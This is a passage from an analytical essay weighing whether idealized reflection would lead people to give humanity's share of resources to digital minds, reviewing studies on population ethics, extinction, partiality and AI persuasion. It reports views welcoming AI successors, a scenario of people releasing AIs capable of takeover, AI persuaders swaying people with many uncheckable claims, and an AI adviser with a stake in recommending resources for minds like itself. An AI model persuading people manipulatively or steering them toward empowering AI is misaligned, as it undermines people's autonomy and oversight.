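| 1 million people at level 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants told to reflect rated the larger populations about half a point higher on average. This supports the prediction more directly than most work on sacrificial dilemmas, because participants could favour greater total welfare without harming anyone. But even those who reflected tended to prefer 1,000 supremely happy people to a billion moderately happy ones, even though the billion would have 500,000 times as much total happiness.

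The second experiment removed the need to give up the happiest people. Its 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same 1,000 plus 1,000 others whose lives were less happy but still worth living. The two groups would live too far apart to ever meet. Participants told to use intuition preferred the smaller population, with an average rating of 3.3. Those told to reflect had almost no preference, with an average of 3.9.

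When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred to add 1,000 suffering people to a world of 1,000 who suffered even more, because this made the average less bad. Most philosophers think this preference is mistaken. Reflection weakened it only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. A few minutes' thought did little to change a preference that careful thinkers reject, so longer reflection might also increase the small shift toward total welfare in the other cases.

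The difference also has less favourable explanations. Neither experiment had a group without instructions, so the instruction to answer quickly may have caused it. The instruction to reflect also included a warning against blindly following gut reactions, which may have suggested to participants that their first answer was wrong. Comparing totals requires multiplication, so participants who took more time may simply have noticed a number they had missed. Reinstein, who summarized two outside evaluations of the paper, calls it a strong start but thinks it needs follow-up work before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's views.

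Participants also chose between civilizations they didn't belong to. Nobody in either civilization had to give anything up for the other to exist, so the experiments test whether people value the welfare of possible beings but don't include any loss to humans.

### Extinction and a wonderful future

Studies of human extinction include the loss of humanity's share. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's thought experiment about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether going from no deaths to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%.

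Far more people die in the first step, but only the second ends humanity. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must care about something besides the number of deaths. The researchers describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They put five versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
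|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the last version, humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe and goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. Most participants then thought that losing this future was worse than the deaths of 80% of people alive. People who counted only existing beings would not give that answer. The reminder about the long term also had a large effect, which suggests that many people had overlooked the future but cared about it once they thought of it.

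More reflective people were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In the American sample, the odds rose by about 20% with each one-unit increase in Cognitive Reflection Test score. The published figure for Britain is 60%, but this is probably a misprint, because the coefficient beside it implies about 16%.

Participants put the welfare of people who don't exist yet above enormous losses to people who do, but this is limited evidence for the fourth claim because everyone in the wonderful future is human. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. They may have wanted a happy future or a human one. These wishes conflict in the prediction, because the happiest future is one that humans give up to digital minds.

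Responses to the sterility version are weak evidence that people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Nobody dies in this version, so it resembles gradual replacement. Nearly half of the British participants, but fewer than a third of those in the United States, thought it worse for the last 20% of people to become sterile than for the first 80%. People with this view might object to replacement even if it left everyone alive as well off as before. They might withdraw the objection if happy digital minds would take humanity's place, a possibility the researchers didn't mention to participants.

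*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed motives. In American and Chinese samples, 66–70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Only the last is plainly about welfare. Digital minds could perhaps preserve the progress, but they would count as future generations only to someone who already saw them as humanity's heirs.

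Americans thought extinction was bad but ranked preventing it sixth among eight issues for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment with 568 people, the researchers taught some of them to multiply the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake. Utilitarians use this kind of calculation to justify sacrifices now for a vast possible future. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, 85% of these participants solved at least two of three practice problems, but their priorities were almost identical to those of untrained participants. The training also lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was, which may have offset any greater attention to the stakes.

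### Humans or robots

*Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (Mamak, 2021) cites studies suggesting that people would hesitate to sacrifice robots to save humans. Mamak attributes this hesitation to people's tendency to see robots as humanlike. He also notes that refusing to sacrifice the robot could be a crime, since current legal systems put humans first and sometimes require people to protect them.

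Hesitating to destroy a robot shows much less concern for it than giving it priority would. More reflection might even weaken people's sympathy if they decided that a humanlike face isn't evidence that a robot can feel.

*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* describes a study in which preschool children judged dilemmas about sacrificing one agent to save others. The agents were humans in some scenarios and robots in others, and had previously behaved well or badly. Children thought it about as appropriate to save well-behaved robots as well-behaved humans, but more appropriate to save badly behaved humans than badly behaved robots. Their concern depended partly on merit, as adults' concern for AIs did in the experiment by Ladak and colleagues.

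No published experiment seems to have tested the fourth claim directly. A direct test would tell people that the digital minds really would have the feelings described, then ask them to choose between humanity's future and a better one for digital super-beneficiaries. Researchers also don't seem to have asked people how much of their own wealth they would give to a utility monster. Each available experiment leaves out a necessary part: a loss to humans, a nonhuman beneficiary, or a beneficiary with much more to gain.

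### People who have thought about it most

Effective altruists discuss digital minds and the long-term future far more than most people do. Respondents to a regular survey of the movement were asked in two successive years whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. In the later year, about 47% disagreed and 22% agreed. Among the most engaged respondents, 34% disagreed and 33% agreed. Among those who considered risks from AI a top priority, 30% disagreed and 37% agreed.

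If engagement leads people to read and argue more, and reflection favours the prediction, we would expect this pattern. But selection could also produce it. In the whole sample, about two people disagreed for each one who agreed, compared with about one to one among the most engaged. Selection would explain the entire difference if people who agreed were twice as likely to become highly engaged as people who disagreed. That seems quite possible, because someone who thinks digital minds will matter enormously has a stronger reason to stay in a movement that talks about them. Respondents may also have adopted the opinions of friends in the movement without examining them.

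Schubert and colleagues faced the same problem when they surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. In the standard version of the question, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. These people had probably thought a great deal about extinction, but the researchers suggest that people may take up the cause because they already find extinction uniquely bad.

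Someone can also agree with the survey statement and refuse to give up anything. She may expect most future value to lie in digital minds because they will be numerous, and still want humans to keep the Earth. Or she may be thinking of uploaded humans, whom she regards as people like herself. Conversely, someone may disagree only because she doubts that machines can feel. The answers therefore show that many well-informed people expect digital minds to matter a great deal, but not how many would accept human extinction for the sake of those minds.

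### Those who would welcome successors

A few prominent people in computing have said they would accept digital minds taking humanity's share. AI Frontiers quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, as saying that human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". Guillaume Verdon, an advocate of accelerating AI development, argues that attachment to the human form gets in the way of increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe.

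Accepting replacement for these reasons is quite different from impartial welfarism. According to AI Frontiers, accelerationists like Verdon want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use. A universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing could satisfy them completely, but an impartial welfarist would see no value in it. Their views show that people can give up their attachment to humanity, but not that concern for welfare leads them to do so.

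The AI Frontiers essay argues that utilitarians are the greater danger because they have more influence at AI companies. In support, it cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be "morally superior" and to improve the universe by taking over from us. He estimates that about another 5% would embrace extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival.

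The essay mentions no survey, sample or method behind either figure, so they are best treated as one informed person's impression. The true shares could be lower if a few outspoken people made the views seem common, or higher if people hide such views, for instance to protect their jobs. Michael Druggan, who had expressed accelerationist opinions on X while working at the AI company xAI, later announced that he no longer worked there because of things he had posted.

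Even if the figures are right, the 10% need not be utilitarians. "Morally superior" may mean that AIs would be kinder and more honest than humans, and someone could want AIs to inherit the world for that reason without thinking that they would enjoy it more than humans would. A utilitarian would care about the AIs' good conduct only because of its effect on welfare.

The essay's main argument doesn't require anyone to want extinction. Suppose voters decided to keep humans in control of society, and some utilitarians at an AI company believed this would prevent an enormous amount of digital welfare. They might release AIs capable of taking over, and accept some risk that humanity would not survive. If humans were going to have only 0.01% of all resources anyway, a strict maximizer would consider a restriction that reduced future welfare by 1% at least a hundred times as bad as human extinction.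 But a person who followed rules about honesty and promises, as Karnofsky does, would have a reason not to override the vote.

The essay acknowledges that possibly none of the employees it discusses endorse extinction, and several of the writings it criticizes make narrower claims than its warning suggests. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy. Shulman and Bostrom proposed their compromise so that humans would keep a share.

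*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein), comes closer to the outcome feared in the essay. It argues that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, but only once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Adelstein thinks these AIs are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Someone can accept this argument without believing that digital minds should get humanity's share. But if the AIs reached that conclusion, that person would have to either accept the loss or take back the decision.

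AI Frontiers recommends a different theory, Eigenism, which weights concern for each being's well-being by how closely connected that being is to the person deciding. This theory is welfarist but not impartial, and it protects humans only up to a point. Suppose a woman gives digital minds 1/2,000 of the weight she gives to humans. If digital minds got 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources, a unit given to them would count for half as much as a unit given to humans, so she would keep it for humans. If they got 10,000 times as much, it would count for five times as much, and she would give it to them.

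## How to extend the findings to idealized people

The woman who gives digital minds 1/2,000 of the weight she gives humans might choose a different figure if she thought about it for a thousand years. The fifth claim is that idealized reflection would continue to change people's views in the same direction as ordinary reflection. Trends among ordinary people and working philosophers can't settle this alone, so arguments about where reasoning leads matter too.

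### What idealization adds

Ideal-adviser theories in ethics hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her. The prediction is about the broader question of what such an adviser would think best overall. An adviser who considered only the woman's own good might tell her to keep her savings, even if the same adviser thought it would be best overall for digital minds to have them.

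In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is there because people form their values in the company of others. He thought an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want under these conditions. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which Fred wants box B.

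Yudkowsky calls this a short distance because Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the mistake. At a medium distance, Fred would need a long education before he agreed, and at a long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Someone who starts to care about digital minds after learning that they feel pain has moved a short distance. Someone who concludes that humanity should give up its share has probably moved much further. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be more cautious as the distance grew, and to be much slower to act on a distant self's positive plans than on its warnings. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge.

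Full information would remove idealized people's doubts about whether digital minds feel anything, and clear reasoning would stop question order and wording from affecting their answers. Greater intelligence alone would do little to push them toward impartial welfarism, judging by the studies of sacrificial dilemmas. The effect of more time to reflect is the most uncertain.

How well a philosopher's views after ten years of reflection predict those of idealized people depends on how the effects of reflection grow with time. If the effects grow in proportion to the time spent, she has gone only 0.1% of the way to 10,000 years, and her views are almost no evidence of what idealized people would think. If each doubling of the time has the same effect, she has completed 22 of the 32 doublings between one minute and 10,000 years, which is more than two-thirds of the way, and her views are a fairly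 good guide.

Forethought describes reflection as at least partly a random walk through possible views, but a random walk can still have a direction. Suppose each year of thought moves a person one unit toward or away from impartial welfarism at random, plus 0.01 units toward it. The random steps partly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of time, while the total from the steady push grows in proportion to time.

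| Years of reflection | Average shift toward impartial welfarism | Typical spread around the average | Share of people who have moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.11 | 3.3 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | almost none |

A push this weak would probably go undetected in a panel of a few hundred philosophers over eleven years, so the panel's lack of movement toward consequentialism does not rule it out. In the model, people could also keep moving apart and still all end up on the same side. But an equally weak push away from impartial welfarism would be just as hard to detect, and after a million years it would have carried nearly everyone the other way. To choose between these possibilities, we need grounds for expecting reasoning to push people in one direction rather than the other.

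### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer offered such a reason in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). A person who wants her group to accept what she does has to give reasons that the others could accept from their own positions. She can't simply say that it benefits her, because they have no reason to care. Once she is used to treating her interests as one set among many, she can notice that her group is also one among many, and that outsiders likewise have no reason to accept what it does just because it benefits the group.

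Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot know beforehand how far it will take them. He argues that it leads people to extend moral concern beyond their tribe and nation, and eventually beyond their species. If he is right, people who accepted that digital minds could suffer would have no principled reason to exclude them.

Reflection could stop at the species-relativists' rule that everyone should favour their own kind. Outsiders can accept this rule because it lets them favour their own kind too. If it were extended to digital minds, they would be entitled to favour each other, and humans would keep what they had.

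Reflection can also refine partial commitments without abolishing them. Philosophers often aim for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. A father might believe that his son comes first and also that a stranger's pain is as bad as his son's. He could give up the first belief, or he could decide that he may spend his evenings and his money on his son but may not bribe a school to admit him, or let a stranger die to spare his son a broken arm. The second option would make his view more consistent and better thought out, and he would still be partial. Which option he chooses will depend on whether he would rather give up a simple principle or a conviction about his son.

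The history of moral progress seems to support Singer, since people have extended rights to many groups they once excluded. However, Forethought points out that members of those groups often won their rights by protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens cannot do that, and developers could design digital minds that never complain about serving humans. If pressure from excluded groups did more to expand rights than argument did, people might not extend rights to those who can't speak for themselves.

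The record is also mixed by utilitarian standards. Forethought estimates that if the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian who thinks most of those extra lives would have been happy should regard small families as a great loss, yet few people do. People's treatment of animals also became much worse over the period in which concern for other humans widened most. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

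### Does evolution explain partiality away?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer made a different argument in 2012, about what people should think once they know where their moral beliefs came from. They tried to solve a problem left by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who found it reasonable both to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's, and could not show that either should take priority over the other. Kahane (2014) examines their solution in *Evolution and Impartiality*.

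1. Evolution favoured creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, so humans would tend to believe in partiality whether or not it was justified.
2. A belief with that sort of origin loses the support that intuition seemed to give it.
3. Evolution would not have favoured the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because people who acted on it would have given up advantages to their genetic competitors.
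4. The belief in impartiality therefore keeps its support when the belief in partiality loses it.

Idealized people would know their evolutionary history, so if this argument is persuasive, full information alone would push them toward impartiality.

Kahane replies that people can't apply impartiality until they know what is good for someone, and that beliefs about what is good for someone are even easier to explain by evolution. Animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin undermines the belief that a mother should put her children first, it also undermines the belief that pain is bad. People would then have a duty to count everyone's good equally without knowing what is good for anyone. Kahane argues that if the belief that pain is bad can be defended, the case against partiality fails.

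De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being, none of them is at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop thinking he is great, not resume their disagreement. Evolution may also undermine some theories of well-being more than others. A theory on which the best life is contemplation without pleasure would be harder to explain as an adaptation than hedonism. People who reasoned this way might reject hedonism, the theory that makes blissful digital minds look most valuable.

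A utilitarian could try to treat the two beliefs differently. Anyone in pain seems to experience its badness directly, whereas nobody directly experiences that her own child matters more than other children. Forethought discusses a similar view, that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and people can recognise it by having them. It finds some merit in this view but advises against confidence. The argument against partiality might survive with this addition, but it would persuade only people who accepted a disputed theory of experience.

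The claim that evolution can't explain impartiality is also open to doubt. Kahane grants it for the sake of argument, but warns that writers' opinions about what evolution can explain often match the moral views they already hold. Cofnas's Oxford doctoral thesis (2020) has one chapter on a possible debunking explanation of universal benevolence and another on a debunking explanation of moral progress. If such an explanation is right, belief in impartiality has a suspect origin too, and the asymmetry disappears.

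The prediction depends on whether the debunking argument would change people's minds. The argument has force mainly for someone who thinks her values are supposed to match an objective truth. Someone who thinks values come from what people care about can accept that evolution made her love her son and see nothing to correct. Even someone who believes in objective moral truth may learn why she loves her son and love him just as much. The argument would probably move some reflective people toward impartiality, but there is little reason to expect it to move nearly all of them.

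### Different ways of idealizing the same person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work Forethought cites, has raised a more basic problem, which is that the many ways to idealize a person may lead to different values.

Suppose there are 10 billion humans and 10 trillion digital minds, and Ana wants to know what she would think if she were fully informed. In one procedure, she lives through a day in the life of every being, so 99.9% of her days are those of digital minds. In another, she spends the same number of years with her family and friends, studying every being's life and arguing about what those lives mean. Both procedures give her full information and ample time. But the first builds in some of the impartiality it is supposed to test, as the veil of ignorance does, because it gives every being an equal share of her attention, while the second builds in attachment to the people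 around her.

Ana could choose the procedure herself, but she may be torn between procedures, or might choose differently on another day. She could leave the choice to an idealized Ana, but then someone has to decide which idealized Ana to ask. Asking her afterwards whether she approves of the procedure doesn't help either, because an Ana who comes out an impartial welfarist will be glad that she lived all those lives, and one who comes out more devoted to her family will be glad that she stayed with them.

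One response is to hope that most reasonable procedures would lead to the same conclusions. They probably would in some cases, such as the conclusion that pointless torture is bad. The prediction would then be that most reasonable procedures would turn most people into impartial welfarists, which is a much stronger claim than that one of them would.

Forethought doubts that reflective people would converge, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, careful thinkers are more likely to agree, but they may find the truth so alien that they aren't motivated to act on it. If believing a moral truth necessarily motivates people, those who suspect they would have to give up a great deal may choose not to learn it. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing guarantees that people who start with different intuitions will reach the same conclusions. The prediction could come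 true if impartial welfarism is objectively correct and people can bear to act on it. Without objective moral facts, it would require nearly everyone's starting values to favor impartial welfarism already.

People may also limit their own reflection. Forethought mentions those who would accept advice only if it took for granted certain religious beliefs or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. It suspects that most people today would reject open-ended moral reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized selves as alien. Whether such people are exceptions to the prediction depends on the definition of idealization. If idealization lets them keep their limits, many will never become impartial, but if it removes those limits, they can reasonably deny that the result shows what *they* would want.

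Some thoughtful people already disagree about what would make the future good. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. On the first view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if those successors reflected deeply. People on both sides want to avoid obvious catastrophes, so they can cooperate for now. More reflection might reconcile them, but it might also make each side clearer about what it won't give up.

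Wealth could produce some of the predicted behaviour without changing people's values. Selfish wants are often easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, so someone a million times richer than today's rich might have little left to buy for herself and give the rest away. Forethought thinks this argument has some force, but notes that the very rich give little now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6% of that yield. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as the wish for a longer life or for more galaxies than a rival has. And a person doesn't put anyone else's welfare before her own if she gives away only what she has no more use for.

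### Reflection with AI advisers

People may one day reflect with the help of AI systems that reason better than any human. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point. AI advisers could settle disputes about facts and point out mistakes that people would recognise at once. They might also think of arguments that no human has considered. If moral disagreement persists mostly because ethics is too hard for human brains, AI-assisted reflection could reduce it far more than another century of philosophy would.

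But an adviser can change someone's mind without giving her good reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare.

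The AI systems seem to have had an advantage because they gave more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

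Another experiment tested generosity to strangers. After talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting effect of either. The effects on policy opinions also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

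If people who reflected with AI advisers became impartial welfarists, the cause might be the advisers' skill rather than the strength of the arguments. Similarly, GPT-4o raised people's ratings of digital humans after researchers instructed it to. The rapid fading of the effects suggests that one conversation rarely changes anyone's views permanently. But idealized people would have many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects would accumulate. Their participants discussed policy and small donations, and deeply held values may be harder to change.

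Researchers could separate the effect of an adviser's persuasive skill from the effect of the arguments by assigning equally capable advisers to argue for and against impartiality. If people adopted whichever view their adviser argued for, this would be little evidence for either view. If they tended to become more impartial whichever adviser they had, and were still more impartial a year later, this would be better evidence that the arguments had persuaded them. The advisers would need to make similar numbers of claims, and someone would have to check that the claims were true.

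The adviser may also have a stake in the answer to this question. An AI system that is a digital mind would be recommending that humans give resources to beings like itself, and a company that sells such systems might profit if humans agreed. The company could equally profit by training them to deny having any interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for.

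### Combining the five claims

Suppose, for illustration, that the first of the five claims has a 60% chance of being true, and that each later claim has a 60% chance if all the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This calculation already allows for connections between the claims, because each figure after the first assumes that the earlier claims are true.

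If 60% is only the chance that each claim is true on its own, the chance that all five are true could be anything from 0% to 60%. It would be 60% if the claims were always true or false together, and 0% if at least one were false in every case, which is possible because five 40% chances of failure add up to more than 100%. Someone who finds each claim fairly plausible may therefore have no good reason to find the prediction plausible. The separate probabilities would guarantee some chance that all five claims were true only if each were above 80%.

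In the first calculation, changing any one claim's probability by ten percentage points has the same effect on the result, so the claim with the most uncertain probability matters most. The ranges in the table are again illustrations, based on rough judgements of how far the evidence limits each claim's probability, assuming that the earlier claims are true. Each row keeps the other four claims at 60%.

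| Claim | Illustrative range | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total welfare over rules against harm | 30–70% | 3.9–9.1% |
| 2. Less partiality | 40–70% | 5.2–9.1% |
| 3. Concern reaches digital minds | 50–90% | 6.5–11.7% |
| 4. It holds when humans lose and the minds don't exist yet | 30–80% | 3.9–10.4% |
| 5. The change continues under idealization | 10–90% | 1.3–11.7% |

Varying the probability of the fifth claim across its range changes the result by a factor of nine, more than for any other claim. Its range is the widest because a trend too weak to measure could decide the outcome and the choice of procedure could reverse it. A reader who prefers another figure for the fifth claim can multiply that figure by 13%, the chance that the other four all hold. Certainty about the fifth claim would raise the total only to 13%.

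The result would be much higher if people tended to adopt the first four claims together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reflection leads people to one simple principle that implies all four, and that otherwise each of the four has an independent 20% chance. Each claim alone still has a 60% chance of being true, but the chance that all four are true is now about 50%, compared with 13% before. With the fifth claim at 60%, the prediction has a 30% chance.

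The evidence for such a package is weak, since accepting instrumental harm was strongly linked to accepting impartial beneficence only among moral philosophers, in a sample that may not be typical. If the package exists, the fifth claim matters even more, because raising its probability from 10% to 90% moves the answer from 5% to 45%.
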